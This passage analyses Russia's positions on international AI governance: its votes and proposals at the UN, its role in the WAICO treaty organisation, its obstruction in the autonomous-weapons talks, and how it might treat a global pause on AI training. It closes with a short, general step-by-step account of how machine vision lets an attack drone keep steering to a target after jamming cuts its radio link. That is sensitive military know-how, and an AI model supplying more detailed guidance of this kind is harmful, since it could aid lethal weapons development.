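Russia faces less opposition in groups without Western members. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a leaders' statement on AI governance at its summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The leaders called for a central role for the UN, respect for national sovereignty and fair access to AI for developing countries. Putin took part by video link because Brazil belongs to the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for his arrest. The statement is non-binding and fits Russia's existing position, so he could support it without making concessions.

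China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) goes further because it rests on a treaty. China proposed it in July 2025, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities. Putin backed the idea in talks with Xi Jinping in February 2026, Interfax reported. Russia was among the 29 founding signatories in Shanghai on 16 July, but the two governments differ on who signed for it. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names Maxim Oreshkin, Putin's deputy chief of staff. Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko's office named Digital Development Minister Shadayev, according to RIA Novosti. Grigorenko's office is probably the better source on whom the Russian government authorised to sign.

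360.ru's list of founders includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India, the United States or any member of the European Union. Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). The total later reached 38, according to Klerk.

WAICO's main tasks are to align technical standards, help different systems work together and encourage open-source AI. It is also supposed to promote safe and ethical products. Its reported functions do not include limiting AI training or inspecting data centres. Grigorenko expected membership to help Russian developers sell abroad. The organisation's headquarters in Shanghai gives China an advantage in running it, but this evidently concerns Russia less than Western influence does.

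Prime Minister Mishustin's government accepted the agreement by decree in November 2026 and told the foreign ministry to notify China, Vesti reported. Under Russia's 1995 law on international treaties, parliament must ratify an agreement that requires changes to federal law or makes an international organisation's decisions legally binding on Russia. The government must have concluded that this agreement did neither, which suggests that the treaty demands little of Russia. Russia is therefore willing to sign a binding treaty on AI, and to complete the formalities within about four months, when the treaty does not interfere with its own programme.

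Russia is by far the largest member of the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU), a trade bloc that also includes Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The bloc's leaders adopted a joint statement on the responsible development of AI in May 2026, according to The Diplomatic Society's *EAEU countries adopt joint statement on responsible development of AI*. They were in Astana for a forum whose main session was titled "The EAEU in the Global Digital Race: Betting on Artificial Intelligence", according to the Eurasian Economic Commission's *Outcomes of 5th Eurasian Economic Forum*. RIA Novosti reported that Putin told the forum AI was a very promising field for integration and that strategic technologies of this kind were becoming important for global competitiveness.

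### The alliance Putin announced in May 2026

In that speech, on 28 May, Putin said that an international AI alliance had been created on Russia's initiative. TASS's *International alliance in AI area created at Russia's initiative* names no member states and describes no powers for the alliance. Putin said only that it and a new conference on computational optimisation had brought together business, scientific and academic circles from many countries.

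Putin was probably talking about the AI Alliance Network, which he had launched at AI Journey in December 2024. At the launch, he described it as an alliance of "national associations and development institutes" from BRICS and other interested countries, according to Reuters' *Russia teams up with BRICS to create AI alliance, Putin says*. Sber said it would include national AI associations from Russia, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Russia teams up with BRICS to create AI alliance, Putin says* (2024). The Russian industry association Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта was already using the name "International AI Alliance" a year before Putin's speech, in *The International AI Alliance is holding a series of foresight sessions* (2025).

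By November 2025 the AI Alliance Network had 28 member organisations from 21 countries, according to Arab News' *AI Alliance Network expands to shape a shared AI future*. Its members are academic centres, trade associations and technology groups, and its stated aim is to advance AI with transparency, collaboration and accountability. The network can organise research and lobby governments, but it cannot commit a state to a pause or any other policy.

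Putin's proposal in Astana for a high-level international meeting on AI in Russia in 2027 was more promising. He wanted it to cover cooperation on sovereign models, according to Vesti. As host, Russia could choose the subjects, as Britain did at Bletchley. If Putin put the loss of human control on the agenda, that would be stronger evidence of concern than his remarks at Valdai, because he would be putting diplomatic effort into it.

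### Alimov on "super intelligence"

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that Washington would start saying "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because the older term made the technology sound unreal. His administration then used the new term for its dialogue with China. On 12 October Alimov said that Moscow was concerned. Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes him as calling the change "a departure from the principle of human-centeredness", a principle he said implies human control over significant decisions.

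A new name does not take control away from anyone, but in the AI field "superintelligence" normally means a system that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. It is reasonable to ask a government that adopts the word how people would control such a system, and supporters of a pause ask this too. Alimov then turned to American dominance, connecting the term with Trump's wish to win the AI race. He said that technology was becoming concentrated in a few states and corporations while illegitimate sanctions were becoming normal.

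In the fuller version that Prime published, he then listed Russia's priorities, including equal access to technology, economic growth and resistance to "technological colonialism". He also mentioned cooperation on safe and trustworthy systems and on open-source models. In the published remarks, he objected to the American word and the American race, but did not say that nobody should build a superintelligence. That would have been difficult to say, because Putin had told Russians in December 2024 to compete in the race for strong AI.

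### The four demands and the resolution of November 2026

Alimov, Repkin and their colleagues repeatedly call for the UN to be the main place for talks about AI, with an equal say for every state. They also say that governments should not use sanctions to deny others the technology, and that outsiders should not interfere in how a state develops and regulates AI at home. News.ru reported that, after the Shanghai conference in July, Alimov compared some countries' technology policies to those of the East India companies, which he said had plundered for centuries and eliminated their competitors.

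In November 2026 Russia turned much of this into a draft resolution, which does not cover military AI. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, adopted it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly was to consider it in December. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored the draft. Its 13 points call for wider access to AI for developing countries, respect for human rights throughout a system's life, and measures to keep a few companies and states from monopolising the technology, according to CNews.

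China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted for the draft, Nakanune reported, so Russia had support well beyond its usual allies. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said the result reflected the majority's opposition to attempts to delay decisions. The draft had a majority only because abstentions do not count under UN rules, as 99 of the 178 participating delegations did not vote for it. Chumakov said the Western delegations had objected above all to the passages on technology transfer and development aid, but he is not a neutral source on their reasons. According to Life.ru, he also said Russia had taken suggestions from various regional groups into account.

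The resolution's call to prevent an AI monopoly is at odds with Putin's claim at AI Journey that same week that nobody could monopolise AI. Russia's actual policy is closer to the resolution.

### Delay or exclusion

Russia has argued that AI should be discussed in other forums, that everyone must take part and that nobody may be outvoted, all arguments a government can use to avoid a decision. It referred the Security Council to specialised forums, then blocked formal talks in one of them by refusing to admit observers, according to a Politico report on autonomous weapons cited in Взгляд's *ООН отложила переговоры о регулировании боевых роботов с ИИ до 2028 года* (2026). Repkin told the Council in September that talks on AI must rest on consensus. Two months later Russia pushed its own resolution through against 57 objections and accused its opponents of stalling.

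Russia can argue that other countries have excluded it. It had no seat at the Bletchley or Seoul summits or in the negotiations on the Council of Europe convention, and it is not part of the new dialogue between the United States and China. Where it could take part on equal terms, it often did. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration, voted for the UN's scientific panel when the United States did not, and joined WAICO. Russia also complains about technology sanctions, and Western governments do restrict the sale of advanced chips to it. Russian diplomats tend not to mention that these governments imposed the restrictions because Russia invaded Ukraine.

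Russia's exclusion explains much of its preference for the UN. It does not explain Russia's conduct in the Security Council, where it has always had a permanent seat and a veto, or the 2024 amendment, which it pressed in the one assembly that includes every state. These cases fit better with a wish to avoid supervision. Russia readily joins bodies that can only advise it or help it export, but resists those that might gain authority over it or whose agenda Western governments set.

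Still, Russia is not to blame for the lack of a pause. None of these forums voted on a limit on training, and the American government rejected global control of AI more bluntly than the Russian government did. Even if Russia was delaying the talks, no other major power was about to use them to produce a pause either.

### A pause that would meet Russia's demands

A pause could satisfy all four demands on paper. Governments would negotiate it at the UN, where each would have one vote, or a veto if they worked by consensus. The agreement would lift restrictions on the sale of chips and software to members. Each state would enforce the training limits through its own laws and report to the UN on its own compliance. The agreement would have to apply to the leading American companies from the first day, or Russia would call it another attempt to preserve a monopoly.

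Russia's demand for access makes it hard to decide where to set the limit. If every country had to stop where it was, the leaders would keep their advantage, and Alimov could cite that as an example of technological colonialism. A limit near the level of the best existing models would fit Russia's arguments much better, because the leaders would have to wait while others caught up. The Kyoto Protocol, negotiated in the 1990s, similarly set emission targets only for rich countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it, partly because China and India had no targets.

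Open-source models would also complicate an agreement to pause. Russia wants wider access to them, and providing it could make a pause more attractive to countries that cannot train their own. But once a model is published, anyone can copy and modify it, and the copies cannot be recalled. The agreement would have to let members share models below the limit but forbid them to publish any above it.

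The MIRI draft would partly satisfy Russia on chip sales, but it would not meet Russia's demand for an equal say or its objection to outside intrusion. Moving the negotiations to the UN and giving Russia a council seat would address much of the complaint about equality without weakening the limits. Removing the inspectors would be a far more serious concession, because the United States could count large data centres by satellite, but satellite images would not show whether a Russian or Chinese one was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

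## Russia's votes and proposals on military AI

The AI resolution that Russia took through the Second Committee in November 2026 expressly excludes military uses, according to CNews. Other governments write the drafts on AI weapons, and Russia votes against them. It has opposed the General Assembly's yearly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems every time since the first in 2023, and in Geneva it has helped keep talks on these weapons from becoming treaty negotiations. Russia has not yet faced a vote on pausing AI development. The weapons talks are the closest comparison, because many participating governments want to ban some AI systems before they spread.

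### How one country can stop a treaty

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework to which members add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

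A protocol on autonomous weapons would need consensus at every stage. The expert group must agree on its report, so a delegation can demand the removal of a sentence in exchange for its consent. The members must then agree to open negotiations and on a mandate setting out what the negotiators are to produce. Their review conference, held every five years, cannot start its debate until everyone accepts the agenda. A country that doesn't want a treaty can therefore obstruct one without voting against it, by shortening the report, weakening the mandate or arguing about who may attend.

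Members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles, one of which says that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because they cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. But their review conference of December 2021 produced no negotiating mandate, in the face of opposition from Russia, the United States and others, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Citing The Guardian, the news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that the convention has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (Its members did add a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing up unexploded munitions after a war.)

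Governments frustrated by the consensus rule have negotiated weapons bans outside the convention before. Russia did not join either the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines or the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which were both negotiated this way. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban on autonomous weapons would achieve little if only countries that do not make them joined, Anews reported.

A protocol would not bind Russia without its consent, so Russia could let other states adopt one and stay out. It resists anyway, probably because it expects that even a treaty it never signed would make its weapons look illegitimate, put off foreign buyers and give its enemies a standard to accuse it by.

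### What Russia says in the expert group

Russia set out its position most fully in a 2025 paper for the UN Secretary-General. The General Assembly had asked governments for their views in resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. In the paper, Russia calls the expert group the best forum because it balances humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense interests" and decides by consensus.

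Russia argues in the paper that international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, already applies in full to weapons with AI. This law requires armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. Russia therefore sees no "convincing reasons" for new restrictions or bans, including a moratorium. It also considers talks on rules of "responsible" military use premature.

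Konstantin Vorontsov, a deputy director of the foreign ministry's arms control department, made the same argument to the First Committee on 27 October 2025. His *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Vorontsov, 2025) cited Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which a state must check whether a new weapon would break international law. This obligation is real but a weak safeguard, because each state checks its own weapons and can do so in secret. In a later working paper, the Russian Federation (2026) points out that Article 36 does not say how to conduct the check and does not oblige a state to disclose the result.

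More than 100 states want new law because they think autonomous weapons raise problems that existing law did not foresee, according to RBC-Ukraine. For example, a commander may be unable to explain why a program identified a building as a barracks, as he could if he had made the decision himself, and a court would then struggle to decide whether anyone had broken the law. Russia holds responsible the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use. This identifies a responsible person for every attack, but it doesn't settle how much that official must know about which targets the weapon will select, beyond the "adequate knowledge and skills" that Russia requires.

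Russia wants an agreed definition before anything else, and it sets demanding conditions. The definition must describe types of weapons and not only what they do, allow for future development, and make sense to engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. It must not limit technological progress or put existing highly automated systems in a special category that needs immediate restrictions. Russia's concern about existing systems is reasonable, since a loose definition could cover air-defence systems that have fired automatically for decades. But in its 2026 paper Russia says that even discussing restrictions is premature until everyone has agreed on the basic terms. Because the group works by consensus, Russia can delay any discussion of limits indefinitely by withholding its agreement on those terms.

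Russia calls human control an important constraint, but the details of its position are less encouraging. It leaves the forms of control to each state, as Repkin, the deputy UN ambassador, repeated in the Security Council in 2026. Direct control is only one of these forms. Besides the measures that Repkin mentioned, a government could test the weapon in realistic conditions, train its operators or inspect its production. Most of these measures would make a weapon safer, but several happen before launch, and the weapon could then choose whom to attack without human supervision. The paper also calls for "intervention by a human operator or the upper-level control system", and that upper-level system might be a machine.

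Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which many supporters of a treaty use. It also rejects the categories of "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", which it says have nothing to do with law. Yet a few lines earlier in the same document, it lists increased reliability among the ways to keep control of a weapon. The two passages are compatible only if each army may pursue reliability for itself but no treaty may require it.

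Russia raised these objections again at the expert group's session of 31 August to 4 September, its last before the 2026 review conference. The United States and Russia spent about 15 hours on the final day pressing for changes to the draft, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by The Insider. They secured the removal of a requirement that a person review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The draft also lost provisions that the weapons must work "predictably" and "reliably", and a duty to take ethics into account. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) gives the same account of the rule on human review. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the closed-door talks, and the Russian foreign ministry did not comment. The story is still credible because Russia had objected to the same words in writing a year before.

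Less than a month after that session, Putin said at Valdai that a person must make the final decision. His diplomats had just helped delete a rule that would have required something close to that for targets selected by AI. Putin could say that he was describing what Russia already does without a treaty. Either way, we can infer little from his remark about what Russia would sign.

### The General Assembly votes

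Russia has no veto in the General Assembly, so a majority can adopt a text on autonomous weapons even if Russia opposes it. Austria has led the sponsors of these texts. The figures below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Resolution | First Committee | General Assembly | Russia | Others against in the Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Against | Belarus, India, Mali |
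| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Against | Belarus, North Korea |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, United States |

The 2024 vote is the best evidence of Russia's own view, because so few countries joined it in voting no. The United States, Britain and France voted in favour, and China abstained (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained. These countries have no sympathy for Moscow, and presumably want to keep the option of using such weapons against a larger Russian army. In 2025 the United States switched to voting no, which made it much easier for Russia to do the same.

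Russia was one of six states that voted against resolution 80/57, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, an account of the Assembly's 52nd meeting on 1 December 2025. However, the UN library's entry for the resolution, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), names Russia among the "additional sponsors". This is almost certainly a clerical error, and the names most likely belong to another resolution. The library takes its list of sponsors from the record of the 51st meeting, not the 52nd. The list also includes China and Nicaragua, which abstained, and Guatemala, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela, which were already on the original draft.

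In October 2026, Russia, the United States, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against a text that called for negotiations on rules. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. This was presumably the First Committee vote, since the full General Assembly usually takes up disarmament drafts in December.

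### The draft of 2024, paragraph by paragraph

The first resolution, in 2023, mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. According to the official record of the First Committee, Russia said beforehand that it would vote against four of the paragraphs and against the resolution as a whole. The 2024 draft, L.77, went further by setting up two days of consultations in New York in 2025, open to all UN members, international organisations, campaigners and industry, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The consultations were to consider the report in a way that supported the expert group in Geneva. The coalition was disappointed that the draft did not start negotiations, and complained that a few heavily armed states had got it narrowed.

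UN members can ask for separate votes on single paragraphs of a draft resolution, so a delegation can show exactly what it dislikes. Russia voted against ten paragraphs: the first, ninth, tenth and thirteenth of the preamble, which gives the background, and the seventh to twelfth operative paragraphs, which say what is to happen. It abstained on every other paragraph put to a separate vote, and then voted against the draft as a whole.

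Russia's explanation of vote, in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), first accused the sponsors of trying to undermine the expert group by opening a parallel discussion in New York with new participants. Russia objected in particular to the ninth operative paragraph, saying the consultations it covered would add nothing to the work in Geneva and could make consensus there harder. It considered the expert group inclusive enough because states outside the convention could attend and all interested parties were "welcome to participate". Two years later, Russia held up a conference in Geneva to keep some of those parties out of the debate.

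Russia also warned that the draft's wording could cause legal uncertainty, because it sometimes used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and sometimes left out "lethal". This is a fair point, since the shorter term could cover weapons that only disable equipment. Russia also objected to the draft's emphasis on dangers, because it believes that such weapons can do their job far better than human operators and with fewer mistakes. It did not accept human rights or ethics as a sufficient basis for a ban.

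Russia also said that humanitarian law did not need updating for these weapons. It opposed artificial deadlines, and it opposed "any artificial prohibitions" on developing and using either the weapons or "the technologies used to create them". The phrase about technologies is the part of the statement most relevant to a pause. A treaty that bans a weapon usually does not restrict the underlying science, but a pause would restrict the training of general-purpose models, which armies can also use. Russia has already rejected that kind of restriction, at least where its purpose is to control weapons.

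A year later the sponsors removed most of what Russia had objected to about the forum. Resolution 80/57 ordered no new consultations in New York. In it, the Assembly instead asked the convention's members to finish the elements of an instrument in the expert group "with a view to future negotiations". It also encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" but left their form open, which Stop Killer Robots regretted in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Russia still voted against the resolution. Some of its other complaints still applied, since the preamble again mentioned human rights law and the risk of an arms race. But if Russia had mainly been worried about the subject moving to New York, it could now have abstained, as China did.

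### Military AI and nuclear command in 2025

On 6 November 2025 the First Committee also approved two wider texts that Russia and the United States both opposed. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the first, on military AI in general. The full Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, setting up a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in 2026. Mexico proposed the second, on AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

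The resolution only arranged a meeting, but Washington objected to it, despite having supported a similar text on military AI in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that Washington said the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Bjertén and Varella (2025) add in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that the US delegation saw any UN attempt to settle AI's future as a "gross violation of national sovereignty".

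Moscow and Washington voted the same way but disagreed about whether the UN should deal with military AI at all. Vorontsov told the committee ten days before the vote that Russia did not mind the UN discussing the subject, but wanted it to do so in the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all UN members, works by consensus and can only make recommendations. He objected to new forums that most UN members do not attend.

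Russia's vote against the resolution on nuclear command is harder to reconcile with what Putin says. The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. Putin drew a very similar lesson at Valdai from the Soviet officer who doubted a false alarm. The United States, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against the resolution. Russia's two papers on military AI do not mention nuclear command, so its motives have to be inferred.

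Britain and France also voted no, although both had promised in 2022, with the United States, to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Russia's no vote does not mean that it wants to let a computer launch missiles. Nuclear powers dislike the Assembly telling them how to run their arsenals, and they like it even less when the text mentions eliminating those arsenals. Russia may have another reason to be discreet, because it reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a Soviet-built system that uses sensors to help pass on a launch order if an attack has killed the leadership.

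Russia has made no formal pledge like the one from 2022 or the November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Putin's story at Valdai is the closest Russia has come to stating a policy. A pledge would require little of Russia and no inspections, and it would match what Putin says he believes. He could use it to show good faith on AI without slowing any Russian programme.

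### The REAIM summits and the exchange of June 2026

Russia's harshest criticism is of REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain that the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in 2023. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the first, and it has not taken part since. In its 2025 paper, Russia calls the summits "destructive". Vorontsov said their aim was to settle standards "behind closed doors" and then ask the rest of the world to approve them. He also complained that experts appointed through this process were giving governments biased reports.

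Russia's complaint about being excluded is understandable, because it is one of the larger makers of such weapons and standards written without it may suit its rivals. It also fairly asks who decides, and by what criteria, whether a state's use of AI is "responsible". But REAIM documents are not binding, so nobody could impose them on Russia. Exclusion also cannot be its whole objection, because Russia raises the same points about human control and ethics in Geneva, where it has a seat and can block any decision.

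Russia had voted against the exchange of views on military AI, but submitted a nine-page paper when it took place in June 2026. In the paper, Russia did not object to a dialogue between governments and accepted that it could cover risks as well as benefits. It proposed discussing common definitions, the autonomous use of force, confidence-building measures and a clear line between civilian and military AI. It said any exchange of information would have to be voluntary.

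Most of the paper covers the forums and outcomes that Russia opposes for the dialogue. Russia rejects a new UN working group, partly because the UN is short of money, and does not want to burden the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has been deadlocked for years. Russia wants the expert group to continue with a new mandate after 2026. It opposes "arbitrary international oversight or discriminatory export control mechanisms", calls restrictions that impede legitimate innovation unacceptable, and wants each government to decide for itself how to regulate its private companies.

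Russia also argues in the paper that AI technologies are neutral, so states should discuss how armies use them rather than the technologies themselves. This argument makes more sense for a program that plans lorry repairs than for a system whose makers cannot reliably predict what it will do, because the danger of such a system comes partly from the technology itself. Russia accepts that military AI carries risks but says that the forms of human control listed in the paper can effectively reduce them.

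### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November with the expert group's final report before them. It contained "elements for an instrument" that could serve as a basis for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text.

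Before anyone could debate either proposal, Russia objected to letting observers take part, including the European Union and civil society groups. The objection blocked the agenda and stopped the conference before noon on its first day, AFP reported in The Straits Times. Six hours of private consultations did not resolve the matter. "You can count on the full, positive and constructive support of the Russian Federation," the Russian delegate told the meeting. Several formal sessions that week were cancelled because of further Russian objections over procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

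In the substantive debate, Vorontsov repeated that existing law covered these weapons and needed no adaptation. He proposed more work on terminology, human control and how existing law applies, Kommersant reported. The delegates finished around five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be legally binding. Any text would again need consensus.

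Diplomats at the talks told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately prolonged them and not acted in good faith, while the Americans sought a statement everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine. The diplomats are anonymous, and some come from countries that wanted a treaty, but the lost days at the start of the week are documented.

The United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a political commitment, The Insider reported. Without Russia, the conference might have saved two days but still failed to agree on a mandate for a treaty. China supported a new protocol or was open to one, according to RBC-Ukraine, though it abstained in October's vote, and an analyst quoted by AFP spoke of its "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Even so, Russia can't assume that China will support it when governments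 discuss limits on AI.

### A veto to keep or a limit to avoid

Moscow's supporters see this record as a defence of the proper forum and sequence for negotiations. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Kommersant that Russia does not oppose all rules for autonomous weapons. He said it opposes fixing bans too early and wants states to agree on what they are regulating before they set a date for signing a convention. He cited the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which he believes governments adopted in haste and with little practical effect.

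Some evidence supports him. Russia could have vetoed both the 11 principles of 2019 and the Geneva compromise of 2026, but it joined the consensus on the first and let the second pass. Its delegates praise the convention, and they began their 2024 explanation of vote by defending the expert group. In October 2025 Vorontsov called it "counterproductive" to move the discussion of AI weapons to any other forum, even within the UN.

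Two meetings test this reading better, because Russia already had the forum it wanted and still faced a real limit. At the September session, nobody was trying to move the subject to another forum and the text was not binding, yet Russia worked to remove the rule that a person must review targets. The November conference took place under the convention that Russia calls the best venue, and Russia could veto any outcome, but it opposed a mandate for a treaty there too. If Russia had cared only about the forum, it would have had little to fear from negotiations in which nothing could pass without its consent.

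Russia regularly supports limits on other weapons, so the reading that it opposes any limit at all goes too far. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 123 to 52 for a resolution against being the first to place weapons in outer space. The resolution calls for work on a draft treaty that Russia and China introduced in 2008. Vorontsov also told the First Committee that Russia was ready to discuss legally binding agreements on information security. Definitions are no simpler in either field than they are for autonomous weapons. A space weapon is hard to define because almost any satellite can ram another, but Russia drafted a treaty without waiting for everyone to agree on the terms.

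Russia probably treats the two issues differently because a ban on weapons in space would protect it, while a ban on autonomous weapons would hurt it now. It has long feared American superiority in space, and it is fighting a war in which drones with some autonomy are increasingly useful to it. The best reading of the whole record is that Russia opposes new binding limits on AI weapons and values the expert group largely because it can block them there. Its complaints about definitions and closed meetings may be sincere, but it has consistently voted the same way.

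### From weapons to a pause

Russia would most likely vote against a non-binding General Assembly resolution in favour of a pause, or abstain, depending on who wrote it. It would almost certainly oppose a Western draft in the First Committee with paragraphs on human rights and military uses. Isolation would not deter Russia, which had only Belarus and North Korea on its side in 2024. It would be more likely to accept a draft limited to civilian AI, especially if China sponsored it and it promised developing countries access to technology. Russia let the civilian AI resolutions of 2024 pass without asking for a vote. It might do the same for a vague appeal to slow down, but an explicit limit on training would conflict with its demand that nobody hinder technological development.

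Russia's record suggests how its diplomats would negotiate a treaty more clearly than what they would finally accept. They would ask for a consensus-based forum and an agreed definition of the systems to be paused. They would try to exclude military AI, which may be why the June 2026 paper suggests discussing a clear line between military and civilian AI. They would want each government to supervise its own companies and share information voluntarily. The MIRI draft conflicts with all of this, since it covers military data centres, requires a register of chips and brings foreign inspectors on site. Even if the treaty's supporters gave way only on the forum, they could lose years, as the sponsors of a protocol on autonomous weapons already have.

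Russia's votes on autonomous weapons are an imperfect guide to how it would treat a pause in AI training. Limits on these weapons are unusually hard for Russia to accept because it makes them and uses them in a war that Putin regards as vital. It does not train models near the proposed limit, so a pause would stop the Americans first, and Russia would give up only the hope of training such models later. Russia might treat such an agreement more like one on weapons in space, where it wants to restrain a stronger rival. That makes its support for a pause more plausible than it would seem from the votes, but mainly for a pause without inspectors, since the space treaty it drafted with China has no inspection system.

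The United States and China could also negotiate a pause between themselves and invite others later, as campaigners against landmines did with willing governments. Russia would then have no agenda to block, but it would also have no obligation to join. It could stay outside for decades, as it has with the mine ban treaty. In December 2025, 28 years after that treaty opened for signature, Russia cast the only vote against the UN General Assembly's resolution supporting it.

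## Russia's military use of AI and its computing resources

In early September 2026, Russian diplomats in Geneva helped remove a rule that a person must review targets chosen by AI. Two months earlier, according to Ukrainian investigators, a Russian drone had selected its own target at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Russia's armed forces use AI daily, mostly in small programs that run on cheap drones. But Russia has relatively few of the chips and data centres used to train the largest models, which a global pause would restrict. A limit on military AI would therefore affect Putin very differently from a limit on large training runs.

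### The defence ministry's plans and its drone forces

The defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces in 2022. By August 2024 it also had a specialised AI department and a separate budget line, whose size officials did not disclose, according to Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024). Sergei Smyslov, a Russian defence-industry expert, told Defense News that AI would go into fast-moving products "where errors are not so critical", including drones.

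Russian military writers are more cautious about AI in command posts. According to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, they would have AI interpret sensor data and offer commanders forecasts and recommendations, while commanders keep the authority to decide. The military rates its own progress on a scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven in use). It puts image recognition and signal analysis at 6 to 9 but language processing at only 1 to 3. The Russian military is thus least ready to use large language models, the kind of AI that a pause would mainly affect.

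The Russian army's practical successes have come from modest software. An ambitious digital command system reached production in 2018 but suffered from unreliable data links and jamming. During the war, civilian engineers and volunteers built Glaz/Groza, which, according to CSIS, turns drone footage into artillery coordinates and cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. Colonel Sergei Ishtuganov, a deputy commander of the drone forces, has claimed that unmanned aircraft carry out up to 80 per cent of all fire missions. Most of these aircraft, however, have a human pilot.

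Ishtuganov's Unmanned Systems Forces became a separate branch in November 2025. *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, lists eight brigades whose place in the chain of command analysts have identified. *Russia Aims to Recruit 80,000 Contract Soldiers for Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), from the independent Russian outlet IStories, describes a plan to recruit 78,800 people, including students, by the end of 2026. IStories found the plan in a document marked "For Official Use Only" on a forestry college's website.

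Defence Minister Belousov said in December 2025 that the army had begun to receive drones with automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). Teslova's *Russian defense minister says Moscow developing AI system* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Belousov promised AI-assisted decision-making in air defence by November. These statements show what the ministry wants from its suppliers, but analysts have to examine wreckage and footage to judge what the weapons can do.

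### How a drone attacks after losing its radio link

An ordinary attack drone sends video to a pilot and receives commands by radio. Jammers near the target can cut that link in the last few hundred metres, and the drone then usually misses. Machine vision, which lets a computer find and follow objects in a camera image, gets it through this stretch:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks the target on a screen.
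2. The onboard computer remembers what the marked object looks like and searches for it in each new camera frame.
3. When the object drifts away from the centre of the picture, the computer steers the drone to bring it back.
4. If the radio link fails, the computer keeps steering until impact.

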